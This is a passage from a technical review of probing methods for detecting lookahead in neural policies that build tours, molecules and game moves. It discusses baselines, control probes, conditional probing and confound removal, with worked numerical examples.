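*Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a tour builder whose decoder updates a memory at every step. For tours, this memory adds no information to the state, because the partial tour is already an ordered list of stops and the memory can only summarise the map and that list. The memory could still contain the distance travelled, which the network of Drakulic and colleagues never receives.

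A partial molecule doesn't show the order in which the policy added its atoms. *Multi-Objective De Novo Drug Design with Conditional Graph Generative Model* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2018) presents two versions of a policy that adds atoms and bonds one step at a time. MolMP receives the current partial molecule, with the newest atom marked. MolRNN adds a recurrent unit, a memory that it updates at every step. The recurrent unit substantially improved performance, but that alone doesn't show what the unit stores.

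The construction order could reveal something about the finished molecule. Li and colleagues trained on orders that are mostly depth-first, which means finishing one branch before going back to the previous fork. Take a chain of atoms A–B–C–D in which D is the newest. If construction started at A and moved along the chain, A may still gain another neighbour when the policy returns to it. If construction started at B and attached A before C and D, a strict depth-first order would add nothing more to A. MolMP receives the same input in both cases, but MolRNN's memory can distinguish them. A probe on MolRNN might therefore outperform every feature of the partial molecule just by recovering its history, so a fair baseline would include the construction order.

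Random draws have a similar effect if the policy makes them before they influence any visible choice. The COMPASS system of Chalumeau, Bonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search*, adapts POMO by giving it a random vector of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. Different vectors make the same network build different tours. Surendran, Fermanian and Le Corff (2025), in *Latent Guided Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization*, draw the vector $z$ from a distribution that depends on the map. The probability of a tour $y$ on map $x$ then averages over the possible vectors:

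$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(z \mid x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x, z)\, dz$$

Suppose a map has a northern and a southern cluster, and half of the vectors $z$ make the policy visit the north first. The policy starts between the clusters, so after one stop the prefix contains no information about which cluster comes next, while a hidden state that depends on $z$ can contain the full 1 bit. After the policy enters a cluster, the prefix also contains this information.

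A probe that recovers this bit satisfies the definition of lookahead, but the bit is only an instruction that the policy received. Including $z$ among the baseline features fixes this. Doing so matters even more if researchers collect hidden states during the search that both systems run at test time. That search favours vectors that gave short tours on the same map, so $z$ also contains information about the results of earlier attempts.

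### Sampling puts a cap on every score

If the policy samples each stop, the finished tour also depends on draws that it hasn't made yet. No hidden state can reveal those. In text generation too, predictions past the next token (a word or piece of a word) depend on the model's own coming outputs, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out. For a policy without an early draw like $z$, the law of total variance gives the best $R^2$ that any predictor of the remaining length can reach at step $k$:

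$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C_k \mid X)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(C_k)}$$

Suppose that from every prefix the policy takes a short completion with probability 0.8 and one that is 2 units longer with probability 0.2. The sampling variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.64$. If the expected remaining length has a variance of 2.56 across prefixes, the total variance is 3.2, and no probe can get an $R^2$ above $2.56 / 3.2 = 0.8$. A hidden-state score of 0.78 is then four-fifths of the way from a baseline score of 0.70 to the maximum, though the two scores may look close.

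The cap on accuracy is much lower for exact sequences. If the policy gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 at every step, the best possible guess gets all ten of its next stops right only 35 per cent of the time.

Studies of language models, which build text one token at a time, handle this differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses deterministic decoding, so each prefix has only one continuation. Linear probes on the hidden states predict the token $k$ places ahead, and a baseline predicts from token frequencies alone. On ordinary text, probe accuracy fell as $k$ grew, and by $k = 8$ it overlapped with the baseline in all three models. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) keeps the sampling but counts a prediction as correct if the actual token is among the probe's top five, which loosens the scoring but doesn't remove the randomness.

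For tours, deterministic decoding removes the cap, but the labels then describe only the tours the policy builds in that mode. The probe can instead predict the average length of several completions sampled from each prefix. With 16 completions in the example above, the sampling variance falls from 0.64 to 0.04, and the cap rises to about 0.98.

### Naming the baseline and the probe

Measured lookahead depends on the probe family as well as the baseline features. Under deterministic decoding, a large enough probe on the map and the prefix could predict so well that adding the hidden state gives no improvement, even if adding it to a linear probe on the same input improves prediction a great deal. Two sound studies of the same network could therefore disagree, with one finding no lookahead and the other finding a lot.

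*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as an "observer-relative" version of Shannon information, so a claim that a policy looks ahead is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline and the probe family. A complete claim might be that, after 60 stops, a linear probe on the glimpse predicts the remaining length better than a linear probe on the greedy-completion value, the spanning-tree length and the number of stops left.

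It should also name the prefixes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* warns that a predictor's average score on a subset of the data doesn't measure that subset's usable information, because the predictor was fitted to a different mix of data. A probe trained on prefixes from every step can therefore give a lower estimate for 60-stop prefixes than a probe trained only on those.

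## Which control probes rule out which simpler explanations?

Researchers can test simpler explanations of a high score by refitting the probe with one thing changed, keeping the same probe family and prefixes. Changing the labels tests whether the probe could have succeeded by memorising. Changing the input tests whether the probe needed the hidden state, and randomising the network's weights tests whether the score depended on the network's training.

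The SynFlowNet study by A S and colleagues ran four such controls on the same data, so their effects are easy to compare. For each of 32,054 molecules, they recorded the 256 numbers that the network's last layer produces after pooling over the atoms. Linear probes then predicted eleven properties from this embedding. Four were yes-or-no properties, namely whether the molecule contains boron, a halogen, an aromatic ring or a urea group. The other seven were drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat), flexibility and a complexity score based on rings. Size is rescaled weight, so only ten of the properties are distinct. The scores looked impressive, with an $R^2$ of 0.59 for drug-likeness and 0.996 for size, and an AUC of 1.000 for halogens.

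### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each molecule gets another molecule's drug-likeness, and refit the probe. A linear probe on 256 numbers can usually fit 200 shuffled labels exactly, but on new molecules it should score at chance (an AUC of about 0.5 or an $R^2$ of about 0). A clearly higher score would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as a probe fitted or selected on the test set.

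In the SynFlowNet study, the probes had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52 with shuffled labels, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the real scores. But this test is easy to pass, because no probe, however flexible, can predict a label drawn at random for each new molecule.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder test. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well on the control task by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

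A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. With 10 hidden units it got 97.2 on the real tags and 80.6 on the control, so the extra capacity had mostly increased its ability to memorise. On a different task, predicting which word another word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0) than on the real labels (92.3).

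Shuffled labels don't measure selectivity, because memorising helps a probe only if the same item keeps the same label. The two kinds of random label are easy to mix up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and A S and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their shuffled labels.

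Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks, by fixing the link between each word and its random label, are unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. They prefer to keep the real labels and change the representation, as in their comparison of BERT with fastText. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about a random labelling, because if a hidden state stores the current word's identity, a random label attached to that word is also easy to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning probes for selectivity by measuring how compactly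 the labels can be encoded with the probe's help, so that memorising makes the encoding longer.

A control task for construction policies needs something that recurs across objects, such as SynFlowNet's starting materials. One could give each material a random number and label every partial molecule with the number of its newest piece. A high score would mean that the probe can memorize an arbitrary number for each piece, so it might also predict final drug-likeness by memorizing a typical value for each piece. Stops on random maps don't recur, but step numbers do, so each step could get a random number instead. This control wouldn't be useful if the study fits a separate probe at each step, because all prefixes at a given step would have the same label.

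### A probe on baseline features

This control replaces the hidden state with the baseline features and keeps the real labels, the probe family, the training examples and the test examples. If the baseline features score as well as the hidden state, the hidden-state score alone is no evidence that the network has done anything useful for predicting the property.

A S and colleagues used counts of atoms, rings and bonds from RDKit, a standard chemistry program, together with ECFP4 fingerprints, which record the small groups of neighbouring atoms that a molecule contains. On a random split of the molecules, the embedding never beat these descriptors by more than 0.036. That largest lead was on the complexity score, a narrow formula based on two ring counts. The embedding did worse on four targets:

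- flexibility, by 0.202,
- urea, by 0.077,
- lipophilicity, by 0.073,
- drug-likeness, by 0.026.

The flexibility result is more telling because they had weakened its baseline. They define flexibility as the number of rotatable bonds divided by ten, with a cap, so they removed that count from the descriptors to avoid a purely arithmetic comparison. This makes sense for asking what else a representation contains, but it would be a mistake in a test of lookahead, because the baseline should then include every relevant quantity that is easy to compute from the prefix, even one that nearly determines the answer.

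The control tests only what the chosen kind of probe can extract from the chosen features. RDKit computes drug-likeness exactly from the molecule, but the linear probe on descriptors reached only 0.612 because drug-likeness depends non-linearly on its components. A more flexible probe would probably do better. The embedding and the descriptors can also produce similar scores from different information, so testing whether the embedding adds anything requires a single probe on both together.

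Some studies exclude cases that a simpler explanation could account for, instead of subtracting a baseline score. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for internal features that promote a word the model will write later. When that word already appears in the prompt, they label the case "can't say" and don't count it, since the feature might only reflect the prompt. The equivalent for tours is to exclude predictions that the prefix already determines, such as where the tour will end (always at its first stop) or which stop comes next when only one is left.

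### The same probe on the raw state

A list of features may omit relevant information, so another control gives the probe the network's own input. This tests whether the probe could compute the property directly from that input.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this control on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. For each square, one linear probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The possible outputs of each probe were therefore up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from the rest of the game,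 so the probes were predicting the network's future behaviour.

"Never" is by far the most common answer, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases that it finds. An F1 of 1 is perfect. Their figures for the separate classes average as follows:

| Target | Input to the probe | Raw board | Hidden state, across layers |
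|---|---|---|---|
| Player's direction | one square | 0.23 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Player's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Box's direction | one square | 0.25 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94–0.95 |

The gaps are large in every row, but the single-square baseline is very weak. A square on the raw board has one of seven contents, such as wall, box or target, so a linear probe on one square can give at most seven answers. Its F1 was zero for three of the four directions. The hidden state at the same square already contains information from elsewhere on the board, so part of the single-square gap reflects how much of the board each probe could use. With 3 × 3 squares, the gap to the best layer shrinks from 0.63 to 0.43 for the player and from 0.68 to 0.42 for boxes. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares, which again helped the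 baseline much more than the hidden-state probe.

Bush and colleagues used the same control to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of coming actions. They trained probes on the whole hidden state to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the whole board, so the researchers concluded that the network doesn't store its plan this way.

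For tours, a linear probe on the raw state would be far too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose the probe has to predict the length of the shortest tour through 100 stops scattered uniformly over a square. Mirroring the map left to right or top to bottom doesn't change this length, so no coordinate correlates with it, and the best linear probe on the raw coordinates has an $R^2$ of 0. A probe on any hidden state that reflected how spread out the stops were would beat that, even if the state didn't contain a route. A fairer baseline would use a probe that can compute distances, or input features that already include them.

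### The network's first layer

Fitting a control probe to the output of the network's first layer shows how much information is easy to extract before the deeper layers process it. This probe often has the same number of inputs as the probe on a deeper layer, which makes the comparison fairer. In the Attention Model, the sensible place for the control is after the first of the three attention layers. The stage before that only transforms the coordinates linearly, so a linear probe there would mostly repeat the raw-state control.

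A higher score in a later layer means that the intervening layers made the property easier to extract. It doesn't show that training was responsible, since random layers can also compute useful combinations of their inputs. Similar scores across layers don't show that the network lacks lookahead, either. In the Sokoban network, linear probes for the player's direction scored 0.80 in the first layer and no more than 0.86 in the others, so subtracting the first layer's score would leave at most 0.06. But this network feeds the output of its last layer back into its first, and runs three rounds of computation before every move. When Bush and colleagues probed the first layer, it could already contain results from the deeper ones. The control suits networks like the Attention Model, where information only flows forwards.

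A probe's shortcuts can also cause differences in accuracy between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with tagging even if that layer doesn't represent the sentence any better.

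### An untrained network

The untrained-network control keeps the same architecture and inputs but uses random weights. The input states and their labels should still come from the trained policy. If the random network built its own tours, the probe would be predicting the lengths of different tours, and a change in score might have nothing to do with the hidden states.

A S and colleagues passed the same 32,054 molecules through a randomly initialised copy of SynFlowNet. For every property, probes on the random network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.016 between repeated splits of the data. For size, the random network did slightly better. They conclude that these probes measure the architecture and the way it describes atoms. Training clearly changed the policy, since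 only the trained network generates molecules that score well, but these linear probes don't detect the change.

Without the control, the $R^2$ of 0.59 could have looked like evidence of learned chemistry. The descriptor baseline already gave reason to doubt this, but it couldn't show how much training had contributed.

Two representations can get equal probe scores and still work differently. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but combined them with random layers. A linear probe tagged words with 96.3 per cent accuracy on this version and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. On random tags, the random-layer version scored about 76 per cent and the trained layer 65. The probe seems to have relied more on word identity in the random network and more on context in the trained one. There might be a similar difference in SynFlowNet that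 shuffled labels wouldn't reveal.

The same control gave a very different result for chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela without the engine's usual search. From a position where Leela was about to move, a probe predicted the destination square of the move Leela would make after the opponent's reply. It was right 92 per cent of the time on the trained network and 15 per cent on a randomly initialised copy. Guessing evenly among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, so the probe still got some useful information from the random copy.

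The difference between chess and SynFlowNet is probably due largely to the target. A molecule's size is easy to recover from its atoms, whatever the network's weights, whereas the best move after next depends on how the pieces interact. Jenner and colleagues also chose hard positions. They kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, discarding any in which a much smaller network gave one of the correct moves for Leela's side a probability above 10 per cent. This filter is another way of removing easy cases, so the 92 per cent applies only to unusually tactical positions.

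Their comparison leaves a gap that the Sokoban study covers. Random layers can scramble the board as well as enrich it, so a random copy may be a weaker baseline than the board itself. A reasonably flexible probe on the raw position would test that. Conversely, the raw-board baseline in Sokoban doesn't show what random layers would have contributed. Bush and colleagues partly address this by probing the network at intervals during training, and find that the scores rise mostly near the start. (They used each version's own games, so the targets changed as well as the hidden states.)

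The chess score also does not show that the information is specific to Leela. The selected puzzles are all ones that Leela solves, so Leela's next move is also the best move. Separating the two requires a comparison with other policies.

### Keeping related objects apart

All these comparisons can go wrong if the test set contains examples closely related to the training examples. If a study records 90 prefixes from each of 1,000 tours and splits them at random, prefixes with 59 and 61 stops from the same tour will often land on opposite sides of the split. They share a map and a total length, so a flexible probe could recognise the map and repeat the length it saw in training. Splitting by map prevents this, because all the prefixes of a map then fall on the same side.

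Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) take this precaution with language models that write out their reasoning, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe fitted on the other four, because hidden states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Similarly, Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on games from separate sets of Sokoban levels.

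A control task can detect whether prefixes of the same map appear in both the training and test sets. The task gives each map a random number and uses it as the label for all of that map's prefixes. The probe can only score at chance on maps it has never seen, so a higher score means that some maps are in both sets. Ordinary shuffled labels don't detect this leak because they give two prefixes of the same map unrelated values.

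With molecules, different examples can be related too. A S and colleagues grouped them by scaffold, the ring systems and the links between them without the side chains. Their set had 18,650 scaffolds. They repeated the probes with no scaffold on both sides, which put the rarest structures in the test set. The $R^2$ values for drug-likeness were:

| Input to the linear probe | Random split | Scaffold split |
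|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.586 | 0.587 |
| Chemical descriptors | 0.612 | 0.568 |
| Untrained network | 0.581 | not run |

The embedding went from trailing the descriptors by 0.026 to leading them by 0.019, entirely because the descriptors got worse. A S and colleagues attribute this to the fingerprints, which seem to rely on similar scaffolds being in the training data. Over all eleven targets, the embedding now led on six, tied on two and lost on three. A study that used only one of these splits could have found either the descriptors or the embedding better, depending on the split.

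The trained network's lead of 0.019 over the descriptors still isn't evidence of learning. The untrained network might also keep its score on new scaffolds, and then it would beat the descriptors too. Running the untrained network under the scaffold split would settle this.

### The present molecule and the finished one

The SynFlowNet study also used only one random initialisation for its untrained control, so the reported spread reflects different splits of the data rather than different random networks. This is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the gap on drug-likeness is only 0.005. The trained results also come from a single network, whose weights no longer exist, so later work can only reuse the saved embeddings.

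More importantly for lookahead, every target was a property of the molecule the network had embedded. In the terms used for tours, the whole property was settled and nothing remained to predict. The study therefore demonstrates the baseline problem but does not test lookahead. A S and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the embedding's real purpose as "sequential action selection, which no probe here tests".

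An experiment that did test for lookahead would embed partial molecules and train a probe to predict the drug-likeness of the finished ones. The baseline features would include the partial molecule's current score and the score of a greedy completion. The random network would receive the same partial molecules, with labels from the trained policy's completions, and all partial molecules from one construction would stay on the same side of the split. The random network might still do well, because a partial molecule limits what the finished one can be. But the labels would also depend on choices the policy had yet to make, so the trained network could contain predictive information that the random one lacks. No published study appears to have run this experiment.

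## How is information measured beyond what the prefix already gives?

Baselined probing trains one probe on the hidden state and one on the baseline features, then subtracts the baseline's score from the hidden state's. The difference shows which input predicts better, but a test of lookahead has to show whether the hidden state contains information that the features lack. A hidden state could contain such information about the coming stops and still score lower because it leaves out something the features include, such as the distance travelled.

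Hewitt and colleagues give an extreme example from language. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word alone predicts it well. A representation that contained the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than the word alone, even though it would contain exactly the information the word lacks.

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline features to both probes:

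$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Here $B$ is the list of baseline features, $h$ is the hidden state, and the semicolon joins two lists into one. $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros that replaces $h$. Any other constant would work, as would a probe trained on $B$ alone. The measurement does not depend on whether $h$ also contains the information in $B$.

If the score is minus the average log loss, the gain estimates conditional usable information,

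$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B)}_{\text{loss with the baseline alone}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h)}_{\text{loss with both inputs}}$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is, as before, the lowest average loss that the probe family can achieve. For numerical properties such as tour length, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that this becomes a rise in $R^2$, multiplied by the variance of the property. One can therefore simply report $R^2_{B,h} - R^2_B$.

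Subtracting the baselined score from the conditional one leaves $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h)$, which is how much the baseline features add to the hidden state. With the best probes in the family, this difference can't be negative, because a probe can always ignore an input. A positive baselined score is therefore good evidence that the hidden state adds something to the baseline features, but a zero or negative score is little evidence either way.

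### A worked example

Suppose that, across many prefixes at the same step, the distance travelled $S_k$, the greedy completion $G_k$ and the policy's difference from the greedy completion $\Delta_k$ are independent, with variances of 4, 3 and 1. Total length then has a variance of 8. The baseline, a linear probe on $S_k$ and $G_k$, explains 7 of the 8, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.875.

The copying network's hidden state contains only $S_k$ and $G_k$. The forecasting network's hidden state contains $G_k$ and information that explains half of the variance of $\Delta_k$, perhaps because the network predicts the policy's route through the northern half of the map but not the southern half.

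| $R^2$ for total length | Forecasting network | Copying network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state alone | 0.4375 | 0.875 |
| Baselined score | −0.4375 | 0 |
| Baseline and hidden state together | 0.9375 | 0.875 |
| Conditional gain | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Gain as a share of what the baseline left unexplained | 0.5 | 0 |

Measured alone, the copying network's hidden state scores twice as high as the forecasting network's, but only the forecasting network's hidden state contains information about the policy's later choices. The gain of 0.0625 is half of the 0.125 that the baseline left unexplained.

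The choice of target causes part of the problem. If the probes predict the remaining length instead, the variance is 4, the baseline scores 0.75 and the forecasting network's hidden state scores 0.875 on its own. Baselined and conditional probing then both give 0.125. But this agreement depends on the hidden state keeping $G_k$. If the forecasting network kept only its half of $\Delta_k$, its baselined score would fall to −0.625, while the conditional gain would still be 0.125.

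In real tours these terms are correlated. A long greedy completion probably leaves the policy more room to improve on it. If the correlation between $G_k$ and $\Delta_k$ were −0.5, the greedy completion alone would explain a quarter of the variance of $\Delta_k$, and the hidden state could add at most the other three quarters. Conditional probing attributes all such overlap to the baseline, which is cautious but can understate how much the network has computed.

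Correlations can also produce a gain that is easy to misread as a forecast of the remaining length $C_k$. Suppose $C_k$ has a variance of 3 and is independent of $\Delta_k$, which has a variance of 1. Since $G_k = C_k - \Delta_k$, the greedy completion predicts $C_k$ with an $R^2$ of 0.75. A hidden state that contains only $\Delta_k$ has an $R^2$ of 0 on its own, but together with $G_k$ it gives $C_k$ exactly, for a gain of 0.25. This gain comes only from correcting the nearest-stop rule's error, so it's worth reporting the hidden state's own $R^2$ next to the gain.

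### Results from language and Othello

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on five properties of English text, using linear probes. Their baseline was the network's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. ELMo has two further layers that take context into account. For coarse parts of speech, those layers had baselined scores of 0.20 and 0.16 bits and conditional scores of 0.22 and 0.20 bits.

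The drop between the earlier and later layers therefore shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02. About half of the apparent loss was information about the word itself, which the input layer already had. Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this when they found that words are easier to identify from ELMo's first layer.

The two probing methods differed more clearly on RoBERTa, a language network with twelve layers after its input layer. With baselined probing, information about parts of speech seems to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already present in the input layer decays, while the information absent from it survives into deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

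For a network that plays the board game Othello, conditional probing finds no gain with one set of labels and a large gain with another. In Othello a player places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so the list of moves determines the board, but only after one works out every flip. Garg probed Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves, for the contents of each square. The baseline features included who had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, but nothing about flips. All the probes were linear. The hidden states came from layer 5 of the network for the first set of labels and from layer 6 for the second:

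| Accuracy | Square is black, white or empty | Square is the mover's, the opponent's or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline features | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Hidden state | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both together | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Conditional gain | −0.001 | 0.180 |

When the board is labelled by colour, the hidden state gives a linear probe no information beyond a record of who placed each piece, so the probe's accuracy of 0.745 is not evidence that the network tracks the board by colour. When the labels instead depend on whose turn it is, the hidden state supplies nearly all the information that the flips contribute. Both results concern the present board rather than lookahead, but a study of half-built tours could make the same comparison with the remaining length as the label.

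### Residuals and partial correlation

One could instead train a second probe to predict the baseline probe's error from the hidden state, but this can badly underestimate the information in a good hidden state. Suppose, with the original variances of 4, 3 and 1, that a hidden state encodes the remaining length $C_k = G_k + \Delta_k$ exactly. The baseline probe's error is $\Delta_k$, which has a correlation of 0.5 with $C_k$, so a linear probe on the hidden state predicts the error with an $R^2$ of only 0.25. A joint probe would predict it perfectly by subtracting $G_k$ from $C_k$, which the second probe can't do because it isn't given $G_k$.

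The remedy is to residualise the hidden state too. One regresses each of its numbers on the baseline features and keeps what is left:

$$\tilde h = h - B\hat\beta$$

In the example this leaves exactly $\Delta_k$, and the $R^2$ rises from 0.25 to 1. Brain-imaging researchers do this routinely. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* predicts traits such as fluid intelligence from brain connectivity, and tests ways to remove the effects of age, sex, head motion and other variables from both the scans and the trait.

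The correlation between two such residuals is the partial correlation. For linear probes its square, or the corresponding $R^2$ when the hidden state has many numbers, is

$$\frac{R^2_{B,h} - R^2_B}{1 - R^2_B}$$

This is the share of the unexplained variance that the hidden state accounts for, and it was 0.5 for the forecasting network. Partial correlation and conditional probing therefore have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators.

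Garg divides by a smaller quantity, the headroom, which he defines as the gap between the baseline's score and the best score that the full input allows. If the policy samples its stops and no predictor can score above 0.95, the forecasting network's share becomes $0.0625 / 0.075 = 0.83$.

Headroom matters when a study compares gains across different kinds of data. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier studies than they had trained on. The conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at about 0.95. The smaller gain therefore didn't show that the hidden state had become much less informative. Likewise, a smaller gain on clustered maps than on scattered ones could mean that the clustered maps leave less to predict. However, dividing the gain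 by the headroom becomes unreliable when the headroom is tiny. In another test, where word counts alone already predicted users' attributes with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, differences of a few points produced shares from 0.27 down to −1.17.

Residualising has to be done separately for each training set. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, accuracy fell significantly below chance. Regression over the whole dataset can leave less association between scans and labels than chance would produce, so a positive association in the training set tends to come with a negative one in the test set. When they estimated the regression weights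 on the training data alone and applied them to the test data, accuracy no longer fell below chance. For tours, this means estimating $\hat\beta$ from the training maps only.

Snoek and colleagues also warn against simply adding the confounding variables to the predictor's inputs, because the combined score doesn't show which input produced it. Conditional probing does add them, but it addresses this problem by subtracting the score obtained from the baseline alone.

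### Matching and erasure

Another approach is to compare only prefixes with the same baseline values. If two prefixes have the same number of stops left and the same greedy completion, neither feature can explain why the policy finishes one sooner. This approach is easy to understand and doesn't require the features to act linearly.

Exact matches are rare, however. If a study divides each of four features into ten ranges, there are 10,000 combinations. A set of 10,000 prefixes would then average one per combination, and a comparison needs at least two. Wider ranges give more matches, but the matched prefixes still differ in their features. Fitting a separate probe at each step amounts to an exact match on the number of stops left, and it is probably the only exact match that loses little data.

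Matching can also bias the score. Snoek and colleagues discarded people until brain size no longer correlated with gender in the remaining sample. Accuracy came out too high, and they found in simulations that this was because discarding tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Their procedure used the label, since it selected people by gender and brain size together. Pairing prefixes by baseline values before looking at the remaining lengths should avoid that particular bias, but the result would still apply only to prefixes that have a close match.

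Erasure changes the hidden state so that a probe can no longer recover the baseline features from it. For linear probes, the regression that produced $\tilde h$ is enough to do this. The $R^2$ of a linear probe for total length on $\tilde h$ then equals the conditional gain, so erasure offers no new measurement. Erasure is useful because one can put the altered state back into the network and see whether the policy's choices change. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying forward-looking representations in language models, cites Elazar and colleagues (2021) for using controlled removal this way to separate information a probe can decode from information that affects behaviour.

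Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information about the greedy completion. Let $g$ be the greedy completion's deviation from its average, and suppose it is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. A hidden unit equal to $g^2$ has no correlation with $g$, so linear erasure does not change it. A probe can still use that unit to detect whether the greedy completion differs from its average.

### Baselines that are too weak

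The unit that computes $g^2$ also causes trouble for conditional probing. If the property of interest depends on $g^2$, a linear probe on the greedy value $g$ has an $R^2$ of 0, and adding the hidden unit raises it to 1. This gain counts as usable information because the network has made the property available to a linear probe, but it comes entirely from squaring a baseline feature, which is not planning.

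Molecules are especially prone to this problem because a linear probe on chemical descriptors captures only part of drug-likeness. A hidden state could produce a sizeable gain just by encoding a better formula for the current score.

Garg guards against weak baseline probes by fitting four kinds of predictor (one linear, one a small neural network and two based on decision trees) and keeping whichever does best on a separate set of games. This raised the baseline from 0.76 to 0.80 for the black, white or empty labels in Othello, and from 0.56 to 0.62 for a much poorer set of features. If the baseline is chosen this way, the joint probe should be too. If a gain appears with linear probes but disappears with flexible ones, the network has probably made existing information easier to extract, and the gain is weak evidence of lookahead.

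Leaving a feature out of the baseline has much the same effect as using a weak probe for it. Garg therefore reports a series of baselines. The first uses only the move number and the square's position, and scores 0.62. Adding the latest few moves raises the score to 0.66, and adding who last placed a disc on the square, and when, raises it to 0.80. A non-linear probe on the hidden state scores 0.89, which covers 72 per cent of the headroom above the first baseline and 45 per cent of the headroom above the last. Both percentages are correct, but reporting only the 72 would make the network look much better. *Before the Choice* likewise treats baselines as part of what "forward-looking" means, rather than as extra numbers to report.

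A feature can also be present but noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt left a correlation of 0.33, because only 40 per cent of the variance in those ratings reflected temperature. This false link was statistically significant in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions.

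Baseline features for a tour are exact numbers, but they are noisy measures of the quantity we want to control for, which is roughly the length of any sensible route through the remaining stops. Suppose that length has a variance of 1 and the policy's remaining length equals it. The nearest-stop value measures it with an independent error of variance 0.5, so the baseline $R^2$ is $1/1.5 = 0.67$. The hidden state contains another rough estimate, perhaps based on how spread out the stops are, with its own independent error of the same variance. Using both estimates raises $R^2$ to $1/1.25 = 0.80$. The gain of 0.13 comes entirely from averaging the two estimates, and would appear even if the hidden state contained no information about which stop the policy will choose.

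Collecting more prefixes doesn't prevent such false findings. Westfall and Yarkoni found that, other things equal, larger samples make them more common, because any association, including a spurious one, becomes easier to detect. Even with fairly reliable measurements, the error rate reached 25 per cent for samples of 30,000, compared with a nominal rate of 5 per cent.

A better baseline helps. If several completion rules together reduced the error variance from 0.5 to 0.05, the baseline would score 0.952 and the same hidden state would add only 0.004. This is the main reason to include farthest insertion, 2-opt and the spanning tree alongside the nearest-stop value, even though they all seem to measure nearly the same thing.

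### Overfitting and error bars

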